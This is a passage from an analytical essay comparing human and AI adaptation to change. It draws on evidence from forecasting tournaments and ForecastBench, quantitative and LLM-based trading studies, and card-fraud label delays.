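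Frequent training would also complicate approval. Patel points out that safety checks before release make little sense if a model's parameters change every day, and suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead. A bank that validates each new version of its model would face the same problem. Using notes doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because a note can change thousands of decisions without anyone creating a new version to validate.

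In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called learning from context "sample efficient" but limited to certain tasks. They were warning against expecting one breakthrough to make AI learn quickly from a few examples on every task. The evidence for sample efficiency is now stronger, since Astra needs about half as many actions as a typical person to learn a game. Learning from context is still limited to certain tasks, but there are now many more of them, including games that no one had described to the model. The experiments haven't established that it works as well when feedback is late, noisy or planted by an opponent.

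## Evidence from forecasting world events

Forecasting contests are a fairly clean test of how people and AI handle new situations. Each question is about something that hasn't happened yet, and the outcomes are public. People and AI can read the same news on the same day, so the result doesn't depend on who gets labels first or how long a bank takes to approve an update. The human forecasters are also much harder to beat than students in a laboratory. Some are professionals, and others are "superforecasters", named for their unusual accuracy in earlier tournaments.

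Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, expects people to keep an advantage over AI in forecasting world events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes him saying that when data are sparse and the environment is in flux, "machines are backward looking by definition". If he is right, people should be clearly better at predicting elections, wars and central-bank decisions.

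The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$ if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program that makes them do research before they answer. They adapt to change by reading current information. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

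Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe a system built by the company Cassi. It breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and discards irrelevant or old results. Several models make their own forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final forecast. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. If Cassi's forecast is far from the market price, a model reviews the forecast and can revise it. This step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. The AI company xAI used a much simpler method, averaging eight forecasts from a model that could search the web.

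Averaging helps most when forecasts go wrong in different ways. If each of $k$ forecasts has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $r$, then

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right).$$

At $r = 0.8$, averaging eight forecasts cuts the variance by only 17.5%. At $r = 0.4$, it cuts it by more than half.

The same arithmetic limits what a person can add to an AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found that people and language models tend to be wrong together on forecasting and social-science questions. Asking the model to look for factors that others had missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an event that nobody expects makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. A change in the environment also tends to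 make people unsure how good an AI is. Byun and Wilder prove, for a simple model of the problem, that people with this uncertainty have much less room to be sure of gaining from the AI when the errors are positively correlated.

The forecasting platform Metaculus gives its own bots a prompt that has stayed much the same since 2024. Metaculus asks them for the outcome if nothing changes, then for one scenario leading to "no" and another leading to "yes", and reminds them that "the world changes slowly most of the time". This reminder resembles the recency heuristic from the flu study and has the same weakness when something has just changed.

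### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus runs regular forecasting tournaments for bots, in which ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares. The professionals answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It also picked a team of the ten best bots based on their results on the other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared ones.

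On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}},$$

where each $p$ is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. An average of −20 is what the bots would get if they always gave the true outcome 50% and the professionals gave it 61%.

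| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 (93 questions) | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 (99 questions) | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer score and a p-value of 0.935, which implies the rough interval in the last row. Neither 2026 result is statistically significant, and neither is the change between them. The professionals no longer have the large lead they had in 2025, but the summer data are still compatible with either team being about six points better.

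The bots did better as a team than as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, but the two groups' team scores were almost equal. Averaging forecasts apparently helped the bots more than the professionals, perhaps because the bots' mistakes differed more from one another. By summer, only four professionals beat every bot. Adding weak bots to the team didn't help, and a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

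The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and ahead on numerical ones (+3.47). Only 21 questions were numerical, so that difference may not last. The mix of subjects matters more for Hatch's claim, because a bot could offset poor forecasts about wars with good ones about car sales.

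AI systems are also doing well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August they held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but changed position partly because people often substitute judgment for analysis they don't have time to do. For a question about Ethiopia, by contrast, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from the election board's documents. A cup has only about fifty questions, though, so luck strongly affects the ranking.

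### Likely parity on ForecastBench

The ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions come from prediction platforms, and a program generates the rest from data such as share prices and economic statistics. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The one-sided p-value for a difference was 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the questions from prediction platforms, which the institute considers the better test of judgment about novel events.

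The superforecasters and the leading AI systems never answered the same questions. For market questions, the benchmark gets around this by measuring both against the market:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{forecaster's Brier score} - \text{market's Brier score}.$$

A negative score therefore means that the forecaster beat the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that on 57 questions from July 2024, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220. The 95% intervals overlap almost entirely, running from −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters and from −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi.

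The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were compared with a fixed set of human forecasts. The superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, while the AI kept improving. The institute accepts that its comparison grows less reliable with time. The comparison assumes that an advantage of 0.017 over the market means the same in 2026 as in 2024. A change in market accuracy since then would bias it, against the AI if markets have become more accurate and against the superforecasters if they have become less accurate.

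The Metaculus contests don't have this problem, because professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In July, Good Judgment pointed out that the professionals had won every contest "by a large margin". The spring results, published on 2 September in Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, removed most of the support that record had provided.

Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It considers discussion and updating essential to how superforecasters work, and earlier experiments found that teams consistently beat individuals. This objection is stronger. Taking the median of many people's forecasts captures some of the benefit of a group, but it doesn't let one member learn about a document that another has found. Metaculus also takes the median of its professionals' yes-or-no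 forecasts. AI systems might also improve with more discussion and updating, so a fuller test wouldn't necessarily favour people.

Another concern is that AI systems copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Dominus replies that the superforecasters saw prices too, and that one wrote that the market's 36% seemed "about right". Copying the price on the day a forecast is due earns an adjusted score of exactly zero, so it can't explain Cassi's score of −0.0220.

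Most AI systems would have done better by copying the price. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none scored significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, Cassi's p-value is 0.004 and the superforecasters' is 0.017. Dominus considers the uncorrected values fair because other people had already singled out these two. That reasoning works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but the institute singled out Cassi because it had scored so well.

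Ordinary models forecast much better when they are given market prices. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without prices and 68.1 with them. Copying the price scores about 71. Many of those models are old, but the result is a reason for caution in applying ForecastBench to a fraud desk, which has no market prices for future scams. It is less clear how much the Metaculus bots depend on markets. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* found that bots which checked similar questions or markets tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.34 across 41 bots, but this could easily be chance given how many strategies the survey compared.

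Good Judgment's best example of human judgment is from March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Futures prices shifted to imply that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts because the Fed had given no sign of stopping, and they were right. An AI system that follows market prices would have changed its forecast with the market.

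Ignoring a dramatic but misleading event is a skill, especially since research on system neglect finds that people tend to overreact when the underlying situation is stable. But a forecaster who never updates would have looked just as skilled that month. To tell the two apart, we would also need cases in which the policy did change. Good Judgment picked the example, and no AI forecaster took part.

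A more recent comparison includes AI. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times tested an AI system on Fed decisions from November 2024 onwards and found that it only matched the market, which the system used as a guide. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at times below 90%. The superforecasters were right again, but their gain was small, because a correct forecast of 90% has a Brier score of 0.01, compared with zero for 100%.

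### Forecasting AI itself

AI is one of the fastest-changing subjects that forecasters deal with, and Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of hard mathematical problems, by the end of the year, and it solved one in September. A single miss at those odds proves little, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest that forecasters are adjusting too slowly.

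They may have underestimated AI's progress at forecasting too. Good Judgment cites a February 2026 survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. AI had probably matched that score by July, though not necessarily beaten it, so all three dates now look late.

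These mistakes don't show that either side adapts better. AI forecasters also rely on articles that people wrote, so they may have picked up the same slow expectations.

People may still be better at conditional forecasts, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. For example, a bank might ask how many more scam reports it will get if a refund law passes. Alexander reports that in November 2026 experts still thought AI systems were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and that in tests about a year earlier the systems had done significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. This fits Felin and Holweg's argument that people can use theories to prepare for a change before there are data on it.

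Conditional forecasts are hard to check because no one can observe what would have happened under other conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to get around this. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, then repeat this many times to see what difference the change made. If AI systems are much worse at predicting those differences than at predicting ordinary outcomes, that would be more convincing evidence of a human advantage than the Silicon Valley Bank story.

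### Have people reached the limit?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting applies especially to teams with simple software. It assumes that most of people's remaining error is unavoidable. Let $q$ be the best probability that the available information supports, and $p$ the forecast. The expected Brier score is then

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

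If $q = 0.8$, a perfect forecaster scores 0.16 on average, and one who says 70% scores 0.17. Even a perfect AI could therefore improve on the 70% forecast by only 0.01.

But the minimum error depends on what a forecaster has read. Suppose an agent finds local election results that nobody else has looked at and that justify a probability of 95%. The agent's minimum error falls from 0.16 to 0.0475. AI could therefore beat people by reading more, even if people make nearly perfect use of what they read.

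Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction hasn't failed, since it is compatible with parity between AI and human forecasters. It would fail only if AI beat teams of trained people by a clear margin on geopolitical questions, and the contests so far mix those with many other subjects. The prediction hasn't passed a hard test either, because AI only recently caught up. Alexander, who generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, considers the prediction a good test of whether human ability is close to a natural limit, and expects a clear answer within about two years.

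Parity is a bigger problem for Hatch's claim that people cope better with a changing environment. If people had a large advantage on unfamiliar questions, the professionals should have kept their 2025 lead, but they didn't. People might still have an advantage on the small share of questions where an old pattern has just broken. Metaculus could check this by scoring those questions separately.

### Keeping a forecast up to date

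None of these scores measures recovery time. In its contests between professionals and bots, Metaculus scores each forecast at a single moment, when the question closes, and doesn't require bots to update their forecasts.

Suppose news on day 10 raises the chance of an event from 20% to 80%. One forecaster updates to 80% a day later, and another takes 25 days. If the question closes on day 40, their final forecasts get the same score, but their expected Brier scores averaged over the 30 days after the news would be 0.17 and 0.46.

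*FutureSim*, by Goel, Chandak and colleagues, comes closer to measuring this. They gave AI agents 330 questions and released real news articles day by day over a simulated 88 days, from late December 2025 to March 2026. The agents chose which forecasts to revise. GPT-5.5 did best overall. Claude Opus 4.6 started lower but improved significantly as news arrived, while Qwen3.6 Plus got worse because it grew more confident in predictions it had already made.

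The researchers then tested whether agents could recover from a bad start by giving every agent Qwen's weak initial forecasts. On their scale, a perfect forecast scores 1, no forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong answer scores −1. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all improved, but after nearly three months of news they still scored below zero, worse than if they had deleted all their forecasts.

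Those agents are several model generations old, and no people took the test, but some questions overlapped with the prediction market Polymarket. GPT-5.5 was at times ahead of the market on the winner of the Super Bowl, but far behind it on a question about the Grammys. Researchers could test directly whether professionals recover faster than the AI by giving ten of them the same bad starting forecasts and the same news each day.

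## Evidence from trading and investment

A good forecast of a share price changes the price once enough traders act on it, whereas a good forecast of an election doesn't change how people vote. Market knowledge goes out of date when conditions change, such as when interest rates rise after years near zero, and also when profitable patterns fade because more people trade on them.

Suppose shares in companies that have just raised their dividends tend to be 2% too cheap. Every fund that buys them pushes the price up and leaves less for the next. If $g$ is the original gap, $k$ the amount by which each fund's buying narrows it, $N$ the number of funds and $c$ the cost of trading, then

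$$\text{profit} = g - kN - c.$$

With $k$ at 0.1% and $c$ at 0.5%, a single fund earns 1.4% and fifteen funds earn nothing, even though the companies haven't changed. A trader who loses a profit this way may never regain it, however quickly they learn, so recovery time is an awkward measure in markets. Sharing lessons also helps less in trading than at a fraud desk. A bank stops more of a scam when every copy of its fraud model learns about it, but a trading pattern is worthless once everyone has learned it.

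Computer-run hedge funds were lagging a rising market in 2017. The fund investor Neal Berger blamed unusually calm markets and the number of algorithms competing for the same inefficiencies (Axios, *Computer-powered hedge funds lag the bull market*, 2017). *Fundamental Analysis Redux* similarly argues that simple, well-known rules can't replace the analysis of individual companies.

Much of what human managers do is also easy to copy. Cohen, Lu and Nguyen, in *Mimicking Finance*, trained a neural network on rolling five-year windows of data to predict whether mutual fund managers would buy, sell or hold each share in a given quarter. investingLive's *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg story, reports an accuracy of about 71%. The positions that were hardest to predict strongly outperformed the easy ones, so managers seem to add most value where they depart from routine. But the network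 was trained to predict managers' trades, not to pick better shares. The predictable trades may also have earned less because many other people were making them.

### When the accounting rules changed

Discretionary funds rely on their managers' judgment, and quantitative funds choose investments by fixed or learned rules. A regulator can cause concept drift by introducing an accounting standard that changes what the numbers in those rules mean. Suppose a retailer has £100 million of debt, £100 million of equity (what would be left for shareholders after paying every debt) and £80 million of rent commitments on its shops. Until the end of 2018, US companies could leave most such commitments in the footnotes to their accounts. Under the new standard, the commitments count as debt, matched by an asset of about the same size. The retailer's ratio of debt to equity rises from 1.0 to 1.8, and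 a fund whose rule is to sell above 1.5 sells its investment even though the business has not changed.

Dyer, Guest and Yu (2021), in *The Effect of New Accounting Standards on the Performance of Quantitative Investors*, studied three changes of this kind. They sorted US share funds by the language in their regulatory filings. Funds in the top tenth for quantitative phrases counted as quantitative, funds with no such phrases counted as discretionary, and the researchers left out everything in between. They then compared the year before each standard with the year after:

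$$\text{effect} = (Q_{\text{after}} - Q_{\text{before}}) - (D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}),$$

where $Q$ and $D$ are the average monthly returns of quantitative and discretionary funds. The subtraction removes anything that hit both kinds of fund equally, such as a general fall in share prices. The sample had 32,036 monthly returns, 6,027 of them from quantitative funds.

| New standard | In force from | Effect (percentage points a month) |
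|---|---|---|
| Pensions | December 2006 | −0.26 |
| Outside owners' stakes in subsidiaries | December 2008 | −0.51 |
| Leases | December 2018 | −0.20 |
| All three | | −0.32 |

After adjusting for each fund's size, fees, investment style and other traits, the combined effect was −0.28 percentage points a month, or about 3.3% a year, while the average fund earned around 11%. The gap narrowed from 0.37 points a month in the first six months to 0.11 in the next six, and disappeared by the second year. This comparison comes closer to measuring a recovery time than any of the forecasting contests, because both kinds of fund faced the same change on the same day.

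The details suggest that accounting caused the loss. It was concentrated in value funds, which look for shares that are cheap compared with the company's accounts. Quantitative funds that mainly followed price trends showed no such loss. The effect also shrank to 0.12 points when the researchers widened the quantitative group to include funds that probably left more decisions to people. Hargreaves (2019) reported that, according to a Morgan Stanley note, the lease rules were catching out quantitative hedge funds.

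The timing complicates this evidence, because all three periods overlap with times when quantitative funds did badly for other reasons. The first includes August 2007, the second includes the financial crisis, and the third falls within what Xiang and Ben-Akiva (2026), in *The quant renaissance*, call the "Quant Winter" of 2018–2020. August 2007 probably matters little, because it was the eighth month after the pension standard, when the average gap was small. The trend-following funds partly address the other two overlaps, because a general slump should have hurt them as well. But the largest effect came in the middle of the financial crisis, from a standard that regulators had published a year in advance, so the crisis may well explain some of it.

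The published version, *New accounting standards and the performance of quantitative investors* (Dyer, Guest and Yu, 2025), is more cautious. It still finds a temporary loss after a few standards that significantly changed key figures, and links that loss to the particular shares affected. But other standards did not affect the two kinds of fund differently, and the paper concludes that quantitative funds are "generally proficient at adapting to accounting changes". The 3.3% in the earlier draft is therefore a fair estimate of the loss from an unusually disruptive change, but much too high for an ordinary one.

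The new standards were public, so nobody had to infer these changes from results. A manager could read a new standard and allow for it at once. Quantitative funds choose their trading rules by backtesting, which means calculating what a rule would have earned in the past, and their historical figures followed the old definitions. Their backtests could not reflect the change until new figures had accumulated.

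### Booms, recessions and long averages

The economist Simona Abis studied US share funds from 2000 to 2017. According to CFA Institute's *Bridging the Fundamental–Quant Divide* (2022), she found that quantitative funds did better than discretionary ones outside recessions and worse during them. We would expect this if human judgment were more flexible when conditions change. But the finding about recessions is based on only the two that the US had in those years.

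Momentum, the strategy of buying shares that have recently done well, can fall behind when the market changes. Xiang and Ben-Akiva use a version that ranks shares by their return over the 39 weeks that ended four weeks ago. If the market's winners and losers swap places overnight, the rule uses no data from after the change for four weeks, and the new pattern makes up more than half of its data only after 24 weeks. They report that momentum did consistently badly in crises in every region they studied. A model that learns its own rules doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. Quantpedia's *Impact of Business Cycles on Machine Learning Predictions* describes a study in which machine-learning models did well mainly in the calmer recessions, which the researchers attributed to central banks steadying the market.

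Averages over many years look different. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compares more than 9,000 hedge funds from 1996 to 2014. It separates funds that trade shares from "macro" funds, which bet on things like currencies and interest rates, and subtracts the return a fund could have earned from well-known exposures, such as holding the market. The remainder is a rough measure of skill. The last column divides it by its volatility, since a fund can raise its average return just by taking bigger bets.

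| Type of fund | Adjusted return a year | Volatility | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro, systematic | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.45 |
| Macro, discretionary | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Shares, systematic | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.34 |
| Shares, discretionary | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Harvey and colleagues describe the two approaches as performing similarly after adjusting for volatility, although the systematic (rule-based) funds have the higher ratio of return to volatility in both groups.

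The studies can all be right, because a long average mixes good and bad periods. About 26 of the 216 months from 2000 to 2017 fell in recessions. If quantitative funds were ahead by 0.1 points a month in the other 190 months, they would have to trail by about 0.73 points a month in recessions for the two kinds of fund to have the same average return. Equal average returns are therefore compatible with a large human advantage in recessions. Hedge funds also differ from mutual funds. Systematic macro funds tended to gain when markets became volatile, which is useful in a crisis, whereas ordinary share funds do not.

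It is also hard to tell which funds are systematic. Harvey and colleagues called a fund systematic if its description contained words such as "algorithm", "computer" or "model". In Research Affiliates' *We are All Quants. The New Era of Systematic Investing*, Harvey recalls being surprised that the word "quant" didn't separate systematic funds from the others. Chuang and Kuan (2025), in *Classifying Hedge Fund Strategies with Large Language Models*, used a language model to sort hedge funds from the same commercial database and got a clearer result. From 1994 to 2015, the systematic funds had higher adjusted returns in all four types of share fund they examined.

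Some of these researchers have a commercial interest in the answer. Three of the four behind *Man vs. Machine* had worked for Man Group, which sells systematic funds, and Harvey advised it. Xiang and Ben-Akiva work there. Chuang and Kuan are university researchers, so their result is some reassurance that the good record of systematic funds isn't just marketing. But average returns are weak evidence about adaptation, because a fund that adapts slowly can still have a good average if it earns enough between changes.

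### August 2007

In early August 2007, many quantitative share funds lost heavily at the same time. *Misplaced Anxiety?*, by the quantitative fund manager Acadian, summarises Khandani and Lo's 2011 analysis. According to the leading theory, trouble in the mortgage market led a firm to cut its positions across several strategies, including quantitative share trading. Its selling pushed down the prices of shares that other funds also held because they used similar signals, and the resulting losses led those funds to sell as well. Dyer and colleagues cite Khandani and Lo's simulated quantitative strategy, which lost about 25% in a week when the market rose 1.5%.

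Borrowing made this much worse. If a fund's positions are worth eight times its own money, it loses 24% of that money when the positions fall 3%, and it has to sell to reduce its borrowing.

Outdated knowledge hardly explains this episode, because the signals could still correctly identify cheap companies and most of the damage was short-lived. A fund that had quickly retrained on that week's prices would have learned to avoid shares just before they recovered, so waiting was better than adapting for any fund whose lenders allowed it.

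The episode is better evidence of the danger of using similar strategies, which many copies of one model also face. Xiang and Ben-Akiva describe a more recent version of this problem. Broad economic conditions normally explain about 15–25% of the variation in the returns of common quantitative strategies. That share rose above 40% around 2009 and again in 2018–2019, so strategies that had looked independent began to fail together. They add that many managers use similar risk controls, which can make them all adjust their portfolios at once. A discretionary fund holding different shares could get through such a week unharmed without adapting to anything.

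### Without the trading floor

On 23 March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor because of COVID-19, but electronic trading continued. In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch compared the stocks that lost their floor traders with a control group. The gap between buying and selling prices widened in the affected stocks relative to the others, and pricing errors grew. The researchers think people on the floor share useful information face to face, which algorithms lack.

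This test compares people and machines working together with machines alone, which is the comparison an employer would want when deciding whether to keep its experts. It is good evidence that the people helped during a severe shock. But it measures how well a market worked, so it doesn't show whether floor traders adapted faster than the algorithms did. It also covers only the algorithms in use in 2020.

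### Language models that remember the outcome

Backtests of language models can suffer from look-ahead bias, the use of information that nobody had at the time. If the test covers 2022 and the model was trained on text written in 2024, that text may include how each share performed. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The correlation between its ranking of the moves and the true ranking was 0.69. For periods after the end of its training data, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero.

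Careless dating of news produces the same bias even when a model has no memory of the events. Suppose a company announces good results at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes. A backtest that matches headlines to prices by date will record a purchase at the 16:00 price, before the news was out. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07% per trade when they were matched by the minute and orders were filled at the next opening price.

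A third problem, which long predates language models, is that researchers often test several versions of a trading model and then feature the best. Finextra's *Humans trump AI at making money in financial markets* describes a review of 27 studies from 2000 to 2018, most of which did this. If 20 independent versions have no skill, the chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

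### Returns without skill

Wang's benchmark is designed to remove these biases. It replays the US stock market during the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026. A model starts with $100,000 and can trade shares in 56 large companies once every five trading days. It sees only headlines published before each decision. Some runs disguise the company names.

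The benchmark then splits each run's return into two parts:

$$r = \alpha + \beta_1 f_1 + \beta_2 f_2 + \beta_3 f_3 + \beta_4 f_4 + \varepsilon.$$

Here $r$ is the model's return minus the return on safe government bills, each $f$ is the return on a common exposure (the whole market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners), each $\beta$ is how much of that exposure the model held, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Alpha, $\alpha$, is the remaining return, which is attributed to skill. The market rose 12.1% in the 2026 period, so a model that kept 80% of its money in an index fund would have gained nearly 10% without choosing any companies.

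Wang ran six models 91 times. No run had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, these exposures accounted for 78% of the return. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended an average of 5.2 points apart.

The missing alphas are weaker evidence than they seem. A trader whose ratio of adjusted return to volatility is $R$ has an expected $t$-statistic of about $R\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ years. A trader with a ratio of 0.45, the highest in the hedge fund table, would need almost 20 years to reach the usual threshold of 2. Most skilled human traders would also fail a one-year test. Wang's check on individual decisions is more informative because it compares each choice with the same trade in a random share from the same sector on the same day. The average run ranked at the 54th percentile, where 50 means no skill.

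The models also earned just as much when Wang took away their headlines or gave them another company's. In forecasting, by contrast, AI systems keep up mostly by reading current news. News helps a trader only if the price doesn't already reflect it. The models tended to buy shares with good news, and those shares did no better over the following week. Fresh context still changed the models' behaviour, although someone has to know which instructions are worth giving. When Wang added an instruction to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets, GPT-5.6 Luna's share of money in stocks dropped by 30.3 percentage points.

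Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tests AI models at two moments when prices might not yet reflect the news, one of which is just before a company announces its earnings. Across 598 announcements, no model beat simple strategies such as buying before every one. Given only a company's stock symbol and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly predicted the direction of 59.2% of price moves from before its training data ended and 53.3% of later ones. When given the company's name, a Google model earned 0.33% per announcement on earlier events and lost 0.26% on later ones. Anyone choosing a trading model by its record on old events could easily have picked the one that had memorized the most about them.

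The other moment, after bad news has pushed a share down by at least 3%, directly tests whether a model can tell a lasting change from an overreaction. After 31% of the 409 such falls, the share dropped a further 10% or more within 20 trading days, and after 47% it recovered at least half the loss. The Google model classified nearly every fall as an overreaction and bought the share after 96% of them. None of the five models chose better than a rule of buying after every fall.

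Live trading avoids look-ahead bias because the outcomes aren't known when the models trade. In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1 in autumn 2025, six leading models each traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 of real money for about two weeks. Two made a profit and four lost money. Two weeks is far too short to separate skill from luck, and nobody can rerun the same two weeks with a newer model. Wang's nearest equivalent is the set of events from July 2026 onwards, after every model's training data ended. None of the models made money reliably on those events.

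No human traders took Wang's tests, so the results don't show that people do better than the models. The models ranged from a small open one to mid-sized commercial ones, and stronger models might do better. For now, there is little sign that language models can find profitable patterns in the shares of large US companies, whether the market is changing or not.

### From fixed rules to language models

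Most of the evidence from funds concerns those that follow fixed rules. Swedroe, who writes about investment research, describes a study by Chen and Ren of US mutual funds from late 2017 to 2019. The study included 15 funds that chose shares by machine learning and 300 that used fixed rules. A long record of quantitative funds is therefore weak evidence of how well a modern model learns.

The accounting study may overstate the weakness of today's systems. All three standards mainly moved information that companies had already disclosed elsewhere in their accounts. Instead of waiting for new reports, a language model could read ten years of footnotes, recalculate the old figures under the new definitions and give the backtest a consistent history. The next time a major standard changes, researchers could check whether funds that use such models adjust faster.

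The lesson of August 2007 applies much better to AI. Wang notes that thousands of AI agents already trade with their users' money. In the tests, the five models that traded more than a few times came from different companies, but all favoured the shares with the most positive news. If many investors let a few similar models trade for them, those investors could hold the same shares. If some of them suddenly needed cash, their sales could then start the same chain of selling as in 2007.

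## Evidence from fraud detection and content moderation

Fraud analysts and content moderators both sort cases into acceptable and unacceptable, and both already work with AI. Banks have to learn a gang's new scam script from its victims, but social media companies often cause the change themselves by rewriting their policies. Language models can apply a new written policy immediately, so they should have a clearer advantage in moderation than in fraud detection.

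### How a fraud case gets its label

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a payment company's system for detecting card fraud. Simple rules block the obvious frauds immediately. More rules and a trained model then score the remaining payments, and analysts phone the holders of the highest-scoring cards. Their findings become labels the same day.

Other payments take much longer to classify as fraudulent or genuine. Some customers dispute a payment when they read their statement, which can lead to a chargeback, or reversal of the card payment. Customers check their statements at different times, and the paperwork adds delay. If nobody complains within a set period, such as a month, the system records the payment as genuine.

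So the model learns nothing at first from a payment that nobody investigates, and later it may learn something false, because a fraud that the customer never notices is added to the training data as an honest payment. This affects nearly all the data, because analysts can check so little of it. The company's records for 2014–15 contain about 185,000 payments a day, about 440 of them fraudulent, and the researchers assumed that analysts could check 100 cards a day.

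The analysts' own labels are also incomplete, because analysts check only the cards the model flags and never see a new kind of fraud that gets low scores. Even an analyst who phones the customer can assign the wrong label by asking only whether the customer made the payment. A victim of the safe-account scam would say yes, so the analyst also has to ask why they made it.

Analysts can respond faster than the model in one way, by writing a new rule during the day. The model in this system retrains only once a day, in the evening. But a hand-written rule only catches a type of fraud that an analyst has already noticed.

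### Fresh labels and frequent retraining

Dal Pozzolo's team replayed the 2014–15 payments to see what the model gained from each kind of label. Every day in the replay, the model ranked the cards, simulated analysts checked the top 100, and the model retrained. Labels for all other payments arrived 15 days late. The table gives the average number of checked cards that were fraudulent.

| What the model learned from | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked |
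|---|---|
| Old labels only, never retrained | 23 |
| Late labels, retrained daily | 24 |
| Late labels and analysts' findings, mixed together | 25 |
| Correct labels for every payment, with no delay (impossible in practice) | 31 |
| Analysts' findings only | 36 |
| One model for late labels and one for findings, with their scores averaged | 38 |

A model retrained every day on late labels caught only one more fraudulent card per 100 than a model that was never retrained. In a shorter set of records from 2013, it caught four more per 100. Adding the analysts' findings made a big difference only when a separate model was trained on them, because the late labels vastly outnumbered the findings in a single training set.

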